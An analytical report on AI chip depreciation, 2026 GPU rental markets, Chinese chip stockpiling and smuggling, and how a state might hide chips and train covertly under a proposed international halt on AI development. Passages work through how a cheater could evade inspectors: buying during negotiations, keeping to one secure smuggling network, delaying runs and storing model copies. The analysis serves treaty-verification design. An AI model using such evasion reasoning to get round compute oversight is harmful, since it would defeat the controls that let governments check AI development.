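When a company buys a chip, it spreads the cost over the years it expects to use it. Amazon lengthened this period for its servers from three years to four in 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). By 2025 the large cloud companies typically assumed four to six years, as The Chip Letter reports. The choice has a big effect on profits, because a $26,000 chip costs $8,667 a year over three years but $4,333 a year over six.

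Michael Burry, an investor famous for predicting the 2008 American housing crash, called the longer depreciation periods "one of the most common frauds in the modern era." Fortune (2025) reported his estimate that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Burry and other critics thought two or three years was realistic. Nvidia replied in an unusual public statement that real-world use supported four to six years.

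The research firm Alpine Macro also thought the fears were exaggerated. It pointed out that new software can make a five-year-old A100 two to three times as fast as it originally was, and that demand for inference, the work of answering users' requests, keeps older chips in use. David Bader, a data scientist, expected companies to train models on a chip for 18 to 24 months and then use it for inference for about five more years.

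Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* made the critics' strongest prediction. It argued that once Blackwell chips were plentiful, running H100s in data centers short of power would become "untenable at any rental price." Owners could not easily sell the H100s either, because a used chip is useful only to someone with power, cooling, networking and expertise, and most such buyers would have surplus chips of their own.

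The argument about power is sound, but only for a company that can get newer chips. At the September 2026 rents described below, and using Parshall's power figures, a megawatt of H100s would earn about $2,000 an hour and a megawatt of B200s about $3,000. If such a company has limited power, it should replace its H100s with B200s, even though the H100s still make money.

### What happened to rents in 2026

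On the price-performance trend alone, the rent for an H100 should fall by about 27 percent a year, and early in 2026 it seemed to be doing so. Rents for H100s and B200s fell about 23 percent below their January levels during the first quarter, according to a report by the investment firm a16z, summarized in *英伟达H200租赁价暴涨143%* (2026) on the Chinese technology site 快科技. They then recovered sharply in April and May. By October, the rent for an H200, which is an H100 with more memory, was 143 percent higher than in January, and the rent for a B200 was 111 percent higher.

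The most likely cause was a shortage. Epoch AI had warned that demand from AI agents was growing fast enough to cause a "compute crunch". In the spring it linked higher rents to the rapid expansion of Anthropic and OpenAI.

In early September the rental platform Ornn listed an H100 at $3.28 an hour, up 22 percent in a month. The Korean news article *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) attributed the increase to companies that could not get enough new chips. A B200 cost $6.75 an hour and has about 2.25 times the computing power of an H100, so customers paid roughly $3.00 per H100-equivalent for the newer chip. The H100 cost more for the same computing power even though it was four years old. Some customers may simply have wanted to rent something smaller than a B200.

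Prices like these are rough. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October one index put actual H100 transactions at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Even at the lower price, a chip rented out every hour of the year would earn about $24,000, almost as much as a new H100 cost in 2025.

Older chips found customers too. The cloud company CoreWeave signed contracts to rent out A100s into 2029, nine years after Nvidia released them, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. On the second-hand market, versions of the even older V100 with more memory sold for about $200 more than those with less, because people had found they could run medium-sized language models on them. This price difference is consistent with memory determining which jobs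 an old chip can do.

The market turned again in November, when rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell 30 to 40 percent within weeks, according to a report by The Information cited in the Chinese news agency 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). New American export controls had left more chips for customers in the United States, while higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centers had reduced demand. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that Anthropic had handed back some of the chips it was renting. SpaceX cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, though Elon Musk said large groups suitable for training were still getting more expensive.

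In the last week of November, rents for the newer B300 fell 5.7 percent while H100 and H200 rents were still rising, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Burry predicted that the decline in rents had only begun. If he is right, and new chips stay plentiful, H100 rents should eventually follow the price-performance trend down.

### What high rents mean for a hoarder

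An old chip loses its market value because customers can buy a better one for the same money. When they can't, the old chip is worth as much as the computing it can do, and in 2026 that was a lot. The claim that chips become nearly worthless in two or three years therefore depends on a steady supply of new ones. If hardly anyone could buy new chips, inspectors who relied on that claim could underestimate the danger of a hidden stock.

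A hoard of chips can lose relative value even while rents rise. In a year when the world's computing power grew 2.6-fold, any fixed stock of chips lost more than 60 percent of its share, including stocks of H200s, whose rent more than doubled. Customers pay for the work a chip can do for them, regardless of how many chips OpenAI has, but a government trying to overtake OpenAI has to care that OpenAI quadrupled its stock of chips in a year.

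A shortage also makes hoarding more expensive. Rented out at $2.74 an hour each, 200,000 idle H100s could have earned about $4.8 billion a year before electricity and other costs, nearly as much as they cost to buy. Plutonium in a vault has no comparable civilian use, so North Korea gave up very little by keeping it there. A government with a commercial AI industry short of chips would bear this loss every year, and its own companies would press it to release the idle chips. A state that expected the hidden chips to give it a decisive capability later might still think $5 billion a year a reasonable price, particularly if a treaty were about to make new chips scarce for everyone.

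## Chinese stockpiling and smuggling under US chip export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies have responded by ordering chips before new rules took effect, buying weaker chips that were still legal, renting chips abroad and buying smuggled ones. No state has yet had the chance to cheat on an AI treaty, so these export controls are the closest real test of how buyers behave when they might lose access to chips.

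Chinese stockpiling and smuggling differ from treaty cheating because China never agreed to the limits, and many of the purchases were legal. Even selling a smuggled chip is legal inside China, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Most of the known buyers and sellers were businesses, which had strong reason to use the chips immediately. A government hiding chips from treaty inspectors would have more to lose if exposed, and would probably take more care.

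### What China could legally buy

Nvidia answered the early controls by designing chips just weak enough to sell in China, and the United States then restricted those chips too.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts the most advanced chips. Nvidia designs the A800 and H800 to stay within the limits. |
| October 2023 | The United States extends the limits to the A800 and H800. Nvidia designs the much slower H20. |
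| December 2024 | The United States restricts high-bandwidth memory. |
| April 2025 | The United States requires a license for the H20, which halts sales. |
| July 2025 | The United States lifts the H20 restrictions. China later restricts H20 imports itself. |
| January 2026 | The United States starts to consider licenses for the H200, a far better chip, case by case. |
| November 2026 | The United States restricts remote access to advanced chips. Nvidia says it has stopped shipping H200s to China. |

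A Chinese company could not know in any of these years what it could buy a year later. That uncertainty is a reason to buy early even if chips age quickly.

### Buying ahead of the rules

In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that four Chinese internet companies had ordered about 100,000 Nvidia A800s, worth $1 billion, for delivery that year, and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for delivery in 2024. The October 2023 rules were issued before the 2024 deliveries were due, and ordering early only helps a buyer if the seller can deliver before such rules take effect.

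The chips that reached China stayed useful. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, according to the model's technical report. The United States had banned sales of the H800 to China more than a year before the release.

China imported almost $18 billion of H20s between their introduction in 2024 and the licensing requirement of April 2025. Epoch AI counts them as about 220,000 H100-equivalents, so buyers paid roughly $82,000 for each H100-equivalent, about three times the price of an H100. This comparison slightly undervalues the H20, which has more memory than an H100 and is good at answering users' requests. The total does not separate chips that companies bought as a reserve from chips they would have bought anyway.

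The evidence of stockpiling is better for the parts used in Huawei's Ascend chips, China's main alternative to Nvidia's. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, report that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, from TSMC in violation of export controls. Huawei's better model, the 910C, uses two dies, and the older 910B uses one. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship 653,000 910Cs and about 152,000 other Ascends in 2025, which would take roughly 1.5 million dies. At that pace, the TSMC dies were enough for about two years.

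Huawei used the TSMC dies at about that speed. Patel and colleagues report that it relied on them through 2024 and 2025 while SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, increased its own production. In September 2025, they expected the dies to run out within nine months.

Stockpiling was even more pronounced for high-bandwidth memory. The United States announced controls on it on December 2, 2024 and required full compliance by December 31. Between those dates, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China. Patel and colleagues estimate that China bought 13 million stacks in total, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. At that ratio, the 7 million stacks would supply about 860,000 910Cs, or 16 months of production at the 2025 rate.

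Yet Patel and colleagues expected China to run short of foreign memory by the end of 2025. If all of the 13 million stacks had gone into 910Cs at the 2025 rate, they would have lasted almost two and a half years. The total therefore presumably includes memory that factories had already used, and other chips must have needed some too. The next source of supply, China's main memory maker CXMT, would be able to produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.

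Chinese companies also stockpiled chipmaking equipment. CXMT bought years' worth of it in 2024 because it expected the United States to blacklist it, which did not happen. When Washington restricts equipment, Japan and the Netherlands often follow six months later or not at all, and Chinese companies use the gap to place rush orders. Equipment is better to hoard than chips because its owner can use it to make newer designs as they appear.

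Huawei stockpiled dies and memory to keep production going until domestic suppliers could take over. This is only weak evidence that obsolescence discourages long storage, because Huawei could sell nearly every chip it made and so had little reason to save parts for later.

The speed of the buying is more worrying for a treaty. Samsung's shipments took less than a month, although Patel and colleagues point out that the government and the press had signaled the rules for many months beforehand. Governments would probably negotiate an AI treaty in public for much longer than that, and a state planning to leave chips off its baseline declaration could legally buy them throughout the talks.

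### The chips waiting in Hong Kong

In November 2026 about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The United States had allowed the sales, but Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports because it did not want China to depend more on American technology.

An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so this stock would be almost as large as Epoch AI's median estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China through 2025. While the world's total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, an idle stock's share of it falls by about 7 percent every month.

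The number may be too high. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) quotes a US official as saying in July that very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips in the quarter that ended on October 25. At $26,000 each, the 2025 price of an H100, that would buy only about 92,000 chips. The rest may have come through other sellers, or Nvidia may not yet have counted them as sales.

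Beijing restricted imports of AI chips even after the United States had approved their sale. The United States approved licenses for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). When the first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, most of each company's allowance of up to 100,000 chips still had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Although Chinese companies were short of computing power, their government was evidently willing to let useful chips grow old for the sake of its own chip industry, so it may give obsolescence less weight than a company would.

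### How many chips smugglers moved

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the first detailed estimate of how many AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Its median was about 140,000. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives the range as 10,000 to several hundred thousand, while Epoch AI describes the 90 percent range as 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS multiplied the number of sellers that journalists had found in China by a guess at how many chips each sold in a year, and both numbers are very uncertain.

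Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, later extended this estimate to 2025. Epoch AI combined two methods. The first starts with reports of chips that left legitimate supply chains and adjusts for undiscovered cases. It gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The second counts sellers inside China, as CNAS did, and gave 700,000. In principle the two methods should give the same answer, since a smuggler has to both obtain a chip and sell it.

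| Median estimate | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| ChinaTalk, 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure and Epoch AI used much of CNAS's method for counting sellers. Trade records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. However, the comparison covers only Malaysia, and trade records often disagree for reasons other than smuggling.

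In October 2023, before any large smuggling case was public, CNAS (2023) forecast that in the best case for smugglers, about 4 percent of the AI chips produced worldwide in 2025 would be smuggled into China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips accounted for 3.7 percent of the computing power that chipmakers sold that year. The measures differ slightly because one counts chips and the other computing power, but smuggling seems to have come close to what CNAS had considered an extreme outcome.

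Smuggling also appears to depend on the legal supply. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of banned chips entered China between April and July 2025, while the United States was blocking H20 sales to China. Demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall after the United States lifted the restriction, although Epoch AI does not know whether it recovered once China restricted H20 imports. Iran's reported attempts to buy nuclear equipment in secret also fell after the 2015 deal gave it a legal channel. If a treaty cut off all legal sales, buyers could purchase chips only in secret, and smugglers could charge more.

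### The prosecutions

Epoch AI's list of alleged smuggling cases through 2025 totals about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The two largest cases account for almost 90% of that total. The table lists them with three smaller cases that American prosecutors brought in 2025.

| Alleged case | Chips | H100-equivalents | Main type of chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | about 80,000 | about 141,000 | B200 (half) |
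| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 | B200 (80 percent) |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | H100 |
| ALX Solutions | about 1,600 | about 1,600 | H100 |
| Janford Realtor | 400 | 126 | A100 |

In March 2026 the Justice Department charged several people connected with Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting Nvidia technology to China. Prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion of servers went to an intermediary company, and that most of what it ordered went on to China. The indictment identifies only $510 million of servers as having reached China, in April and May 2025.

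Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. When Nvidia checked the company's data centers, it found only about 86,000. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but Epoch AI considers it possible that none did.

On December 8, 2026, the Justice Department added a Chinese executive to the Supermicro case. Scribner (2026), in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*, reports allegations that he financed servers for Megaspeed, used his own companies to disguise the orders and helped coordinate shipments to China. The department describes him and one of the original defendants as fugitives, and another original defendant is awaiting trial. In April, Epoch AI had treated Megaspeed and the intermediary in the Supermicro case as separate companies. They may well be, but if some of the same servers appear in both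 cases, the total of alleged diversions is too high because it counts those servers twice.

In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager, in a case involving 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). At the usual eight chips per server, that is about 1,040 chips. In October, American authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company whom they accuse of helping to smuggle more than $300 million of servers, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

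### Buyers moved to newer chips

Early smuggling cases involved A100s, often a few dozen at a time. By 2024, H100s and H200s made up about 83 percent of smuggled chips, in Epoch AI's estimate. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee in 2025 described H100 deals worth more than $100 million and cited reports that smugglers had begun to offer Blackwell chips. The Supermicro indictment describes shipments of Blackwell B200s from April 2025, the year after Nvidia introduced them. Epoch AI estimates that Blackwells made up about half of the chips smuggled in 2025.

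The number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, but their combined computing power tripled because the average smuggled chip went from 0.94 H100-equivalents to 1.71.

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) attributes the demand for American chips to their better performance, larger supply and more mature software. Covert buyers also have reason to prefer the newest chips because they need to smuggle fewer of them. About 44,000 B200s provide as much computing power as 100,000 H100s, so smugglers have fewer chances to make a mistake.

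Buyers still wanted the older chips. In late October 2026 a mainland seller quoted roughly three times the previous year's price for a server with eight H200s, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). The quote doesn't show that anyone paid that price, but the same month a Chinese university's procurement notice listed two H200s at 437,350 yuan each (around $60,000), more than twice what an H100 cost outside China in 2025. Scarcity had likewise raised rents for old chips in the United States that year.

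Chinese companies could also avoid owning aging chips by renting newer ones. Patel and colleagues note that ByteDance could rent the latest Blackwells from American cloud companies, generally without breaking the export rules. A company that rents can switch to better chips when they appear, but it loses access if the cloud company cuts it off. In November 2026, the Commerce Department took a step toward cutting off access with an interim rule meant to stop customers from using foreign data centers to get around its controls on physical chips (BIS, 2026). Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that data centers abroad must now identify the end users when they serve companies in China. A state planning for a treaty would also worry about being cut off, so it would have more reason to own chips than to rent them.

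### The burden of renewal

If the world's computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate that Epoch AI estimates for chip sales, a state that wants to keep a constant share must turn a holding of *H* into 2.5*H* by the end of the year. It has to acquire

2.5*H* − *H* = 1.5*H*,

or one and a half times everything it already has. If 9 percent of its chips fail during the year, it needs about 1.6*H*. The next year's purchase has to be 2.5 times as large again, so in year *n* the state must buy 1.5 × 2.5^(*n*−1) times its original holding.

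For a state that starts with 100,000 H100-equivalents, this means buying 150,000 more in the first year and almost 5.9 million in the fifth. The fifth year's purchase alone would be nearly nine times Epoch AI's median estimate of all the AI compute smuggled into China through 2025.

Keeping pace with growth in the world's computing power looks easier when measured as a share of the market. A buyer with half a percent of the world's computing power needs to acquire only half a percent of what the world adds each year, and that fraction never rises. Chinese buyers collectively more than kept pace in 2025. By Epoch AI's median estimates, smuggled chips made up about 2.4 percent of the world total at the end of 2024 and 3.3 percent a year later, even though the world total tripled. To keep that share through 2026, smugglers would have had to bring in roughly another million H100-equivalents,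 but Epoch AI thought the breakup of several large operations might reduce the flow.

The risk of exposure accumulates too. If each year of buying carries an assumed 20 percent chance of exposure, independent of the other years, the chance of avoiding exposure for *n* years is 0.8^*n*, or 33 percent after five years. Epoch AI guesses that investigators and journalists have detected about a quarter of the smuggled computing power, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, but that is a share of the total rather than a yearly risk to one buyer.

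A constant risk understates the risk to a buyer whose purchases keep growing. The last column of the table instead assumes that every chip carries the same small risk, so the total risk starts at the same 20 percent and grows with the number of chips. Computing power per chip grew about 1.5-fold a year between the H100 and the B200, so a buyer who needs to purchase 2.5 times as much computing power each year needs about 1.67 times as many chips.

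| Year | Computing power to buy, compared with the original holding | Chance of no exposure so far, constant risk | Chance of no exposure so far, risk grows with chips bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 3.8 times | 64% | 55% |
| 3 | 9.4 times | 51% | 30% |
| 4 | 23 times | 41% | 11% |
| 5 | 59 times | 33% | 2% |

A state that only wanted to replace broken chips would need to buy 9 percent of its holding each year, instead of the 150 percent needed to keep up with rivals.

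### Why exposures come in clusters

The calculation treats the chance of detection in each year as independent, but a buyer usually returns to the same suppliers. If investigators catch one supplier, they can also trace its earlier sales, so a single arrest could expose five years of previously undetected purchases. Epoch AI gives the tracing of earlier sales as a reason why its detection rate for chips is higher than the rates for some other smuggled goods.

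Relying on one supplier can also improve the odds of escaping altogether. Suppose half of all smuggling networks are completely secure and the other half have a 40 percent chance of exposure each year. The average risk in the first year is still 20 percent, but a buyer who picks one network at random and stays with it has a 54 percent chance of five clean years:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6^5 = 0.54.

Each year without detection also makes it more likely that the buyer chose a secure network. After one such year, the risk of detection in the next falls from 20 to 15 percent. Inspectors who see no violations for several years might therefore be watching either an honest state or one that smuggles chips through a secure network.

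The risk of smuggling also changes as smugglers and governments learn. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, describes China's ability to acquire restricted chips as "sustained and adaptive." The November 2026 rule added license requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the United States considered unusually likely to be used for diversion. A buyer who had estimated the risk of a route through one of those countries in 2024 would have had to revise that estimate. Politics also affects the risk, because officials who know about a suspicious company may disagree about whether to act.

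That seems to have happened with Megaspeed, whose exposure took years. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron) reports that American officials identified suspicious activity in 2024. Singapore opened an investigation in February 2025. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list that June, after investigators asked for its sales records. But Megaspeed then imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips, according to a Bloomberg investigation described in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department did not blacklist the company until November 2026, although four departments had wanted it to for months.

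For a state under a treaty, the moment that matters might be the first credible suspicion, when other governments could demand an inspection, or it might be two years later, when they agreed on a response. A cheater who expected such a delay could keep buying chips during it. If the later moment is what counts, five years of covert purchases would be far more feasible than a 33 percent chance suggests.

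The smuggling record should be much less encouraging to a state that needed complete secrecy. By the end of 2025, journalists and prosecutors had described at least a dozen Chinese smuggling cases, from a student with six chips to the tens of thousands allegedly missing from Megaspeed. A single confirmed case could show that a state had broken a treaty. A small government program might leave fewer traces than dozens of competing dealers looking for customers, but it could not stay small if it tried to keep pace with the world's computing power.

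The penalties so far have fallen mainly on the sellers. The executive charged in December 2026 faces up to 30 years in prison, while the companies that ended up with smuggled chips have generally kept them. CNAS says China's long history of smuggling American technology has rarely led to criminal or civil penalties. A buyer in China can be caught and keep its chips, as North Korea kept what it had hidden after it was caught in 1992. Blacklisting can still do the buyer some damage later, because a listed company struggles to get spare parts and software updates for the equipment it already runs.

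## A hidden stock of AI chips under a halt on AI development

Old AI chips lose relative value because rivals keep buying more and better ones. A treaty that halted AI development would slow both trends, so chips that a state hid just before the treaty began would stay competitive for much longer than chips hidden today. Training methods would probably still improve a little, which would make the hidden chips more capable over time.

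### What the draft agreement would ban

Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI propose a halt on AI development in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define superintelligence as AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. They want the halt to last until researchers can build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

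No one could train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and developers could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. The 10^24 FLOP limit is low by current standards, since DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train V3 in 2024.

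Governments would also have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists own that many. Running efficiently, they would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Larger clusters could get there much sooner:

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|
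| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

On this schedule, inspectors would register clusters of each size at about the time their owners could finish a forbidden run. The stricter treaty text gives governments 120 days to register everything, but Scher and colleagues expect the search for the smallest clusters to take up to two years. They accept that a staged process might give states more chances to hide chips.

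The draft would also ban research into more efficient chips, chipmaking and better general-purpose training methods. The United States and China could cap chip production at a level that lets owners replace aging chips but not build a reserve.

These measures would remove most causes of obsolescence, yet Scher and colleagues still rely on obsolescence in one of their proposals. They would approve chip sales between members more readily than sales of chipmaking equipment, because a chip's life is "typically only a few years." But companies usually retire chips that early to make room for better ones, and the treaty would ban the research that produces better chips.

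Scher and colleagues reject the obsolescence argument that governments need not track down existing chips because new ones will soon greatly outnumber them. They reply that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just from their share of the total.

### How a halt preserves a hoard's value

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates how fast AI would still advance under the draft agreement. After corresponding with Scher and colleagues, Rahman assumes yearly growth of 6 percent in price-performance, 50 percent in the efficiency of algorithms and 3 percent in spending, which is roughly the rate of ordinary economic growth. All three numbers are educated guesses about an unsigned treaty. The draft aims to stop progress in chips and algorithms completely, but Rahman considers a partial slowdown more realistic.

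If price-performance improved by 6 percent a year, the cost of buying a hoard's computing power new would halve in about 12 years (ln 2 / ln 1.06), compared with 2.2 years at today's rate. The hoard's share of the world's computing power would also shrink slowly. The table assumes that the world total would grow about 9 percent a year under the treaty, which is the combined rate for price-performance and spending.

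| | Today's trends, after 5 years | Under the treaty, after 5 years | Under the treaty, after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the same computing power, compared with the original | 21% | 75% | 56% |
| Share of world computing power, starting at 1% | 0.01% | 0.64% | 0.42% |
| Computing needed to train a given model, compared with the original | 0.4% | 13% | 1.7% |

The last row shows the benefit of better algorithms. If algorithms improved by 50 percent a year, a fixed stock of chips could do about five times as much (1.5^4) after four years. If the chips ran constantly and 9 percent failed each year, the survivors could still do about 3.5 times as much as the full stock could at the start. Chips in dry storage would keep nearly all of the fivefold gain.

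Under a halt, a hoarder of AI chips would keep most of its position relative to its rivals, though it would gain less from better algorithms than it would today. Algorithms now improve about threefold a year, faster than they would under a treaty, so a hoard's absolute value grows faster without one. But without a treaty, the hoarder's rivals also run those algorithms on far more chips every year.

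A state hiding chips might also have trouble getting better algorithms, because the treaty would ban much of the research and its publication. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to such research, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects that other states might notice if a government recruited top researchers for a secret program, but adds that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves. A state could run such systems on its hidden chips, and they might develop some of the algorithms that would make those chips more useful.

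### The longest training run worth starting

Slower progress would also lengthen the longest training run worth starting. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues derived that limit in *The longest training run* in 2022. For a developer with a deadline *D* years away and progress at a rate *g*, they took the effective amount of training, e^(*gs*) × (*D* − *s*), and set its derivative with respect to the waiting time *s* to zero:

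*g* × e^(*gs*) × (*D* − *s*) − e^(*gs*) = 0.

Dividing by e^(*gs*) gives *D* − *s* = 1/*g*. The developer should keep waiting while more than 1/*g* years remain, because the gain from further progress is then larger than the loss from having less time.

Price-performance, algorithms and spending all add to effective training. Their yearly growth factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and the longest run worth starting is

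*T* = 1 / (*gH* + *gS* + *gI*),

where *gH* is the growth rate of hardware price-performance, *gS* that of algorithms (software) and *gI* that of spending (investment). Each rate is the natural logarithm of a yearly growth factor. For 6 percent growth, for example, it is ln 1.06, or 0.058. Rahman calculates *T* for both sets of rates:

| | Today | Under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Price-performance, *gH* | ln 1.37 = 0.315 | ln 1.06 = 0.058 |
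| Algorithms, *gS* | ln 3 = 1.099 | ln 1.5 = 0.405 |
| Spending, *gI* | ln 3.5 = 1.253 | ln 1.03 = 0.030 |
| Total | 2.666 | 0.493 |
| Longest run worth starting | 4.5 months | 740 days |

Algorithms account for 82 percent of the total under the treaty, so the two-year figure depends mostly on how well the research ban works. If the ban worked perfectly, a run of up to 11 years could be worth starting. If it failed completely and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the longest run worth starting would be about 10 months.

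The formula assumes that the developer buys all its chips at the start. Epoch AI now leaves out the spending term, because developers can add new chips during a run. At current rates of progress in hardware and algorithms, it estimates that the longest worthwhile run is 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. Leaving out spending raises the result under the treaty only slightly, from 740 to about 790 days.

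Some readers of *The longest training run* objected that developers can save a partly trained model and continue training it with better methods. That would make long runs more attractive, but it doesn't always work well. Another reader pointed to OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2, whose developers kept changing its design during training. When they started from scratch with the final design, they needed only about 20 percent as much training.

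A hoarder that can't get more chips benefits only from better algorithms. If it wants to train a particular model as soon as possible, and the run would take *R* years with today's algorithms, then waiting *s* years before starting means finishing after

*s* + *R* × e^(−*gS* × *s*)

years. At 50 percent algorithmic progress a year, the hoarder should start at once if the run would take less than 1/*gS*, or about 2.5 years. Otherwise it should wait until the run would take 2.5 years. A hoard that needed ten years for the job today could sit idle for three and a half years, train for two and a half, and finish in six. A state with a small stock might therefore have a good reason to leave it in storage, provided it could learn about the better algorithms.

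### A finished model and an unused chip

Parshall uses the same rates to estimate how quickly covert computing loses value. These rates make sense for a finished model in a race, because better chips, better algorithms and more spending all help a rival surpass it. At the treaty's combined rate of 0.493, the model's relative value halves in about 17 months and falls to 37 percent after 740 days.

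The sum is wrong for chips that the hoarder has not yet used, because better algorithms help the hoarder as well as its rivals. Only growth in price-performance and spending reduces the relative value of these chips. Under the treaty, those two growth rates add up to 0.088 a year, so the chips' relative value takes about eight years to halve. Their absolute value rises as algorithms improve.

Even for a finished model, the calculation needs a rival who is free to do a larger or better run later. The draft agreement would forbid that. A covert model trained with 10^27 FLOP would have used a thousand times the legal limit. If algorithms improved 50 percent a year and the limit stayed at 10^24 FLOP, law-abiding developers would need

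ln 1,000 / ln 1.5 ≈ 17 years

to match it. They might never do so, because Scher and colleagues expect to lower the limit if algorithms improve. Only another cheater, or a state outside the treaty, could make the covert model obsolete sooner.

Cheating on a small scale would gain much less. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and people could keep using them under the draft. A state that secretly trained a model just over the limit would probably have nothing better than what was already available, unless its algorithms had improved a good deal. To beat the best models that existed when the halt began, it would need a much larger training run and many more hidden chips.

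### One training run may be enough

A hoard doesn't have to stay useful for decades if its owner needs it for only one training run. Barnett points out that a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model but can then run it on a few. The weights of the largest open models (the numbers that training produces) take up about one terabyte and would fit in the memory of 16 H100s. A state could therefore run the finished model on a cluster too small for the draft agreement to cover.

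The government could also store copies of the trained model for later. Inspectors could confiscate every hidden chip without finding every copy, and ordinary training already leaves many copies on different machines. Barnett says that verifying a model's deletion is an unsolved problem. A government that really had deleted its model might be unable to convince its rivals. A trained model is the stored product of the chips' work, much as Iran's enriched uranium is the stored product of its centrifuges' work, but the model's owner can also copy it almost for free.

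This makes the short physical life of chips less of an obstacle. If 9 percent failed each year, a hoard of 20,000 chips would lose about 17 percent during a two-year run. A state that couldn't repair any of them could make up for the losses by starting with about 22,000.

The finished model would have its own limits, because a few chips can run only a few copies of a large model at a time. Some uses might need thousands of copies, or copies that each work on a problem for a long time. Barnett notes that such uses might be possible only on large clusters, which inspectors would already monitor. A state planning them would need to keep its hidden chips after training. Scher and colleagues think defenders may eventually be able to secure critical computer systems against AI attacks, which would remove some of the absolute value of a model kept for such attacks. They are much less hopeful about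 defenses against biological weapons.

### How quickly inspectors must find a hidden run

Parshall's two-year target for finding a covert training network comes from the 740-day limit under the treaty. So does his figure of about 20,000 H100s for a 10^27 FLOP run:

10^27 / (1.979 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 740 × 86,400) ≈ 19,800 H100s.

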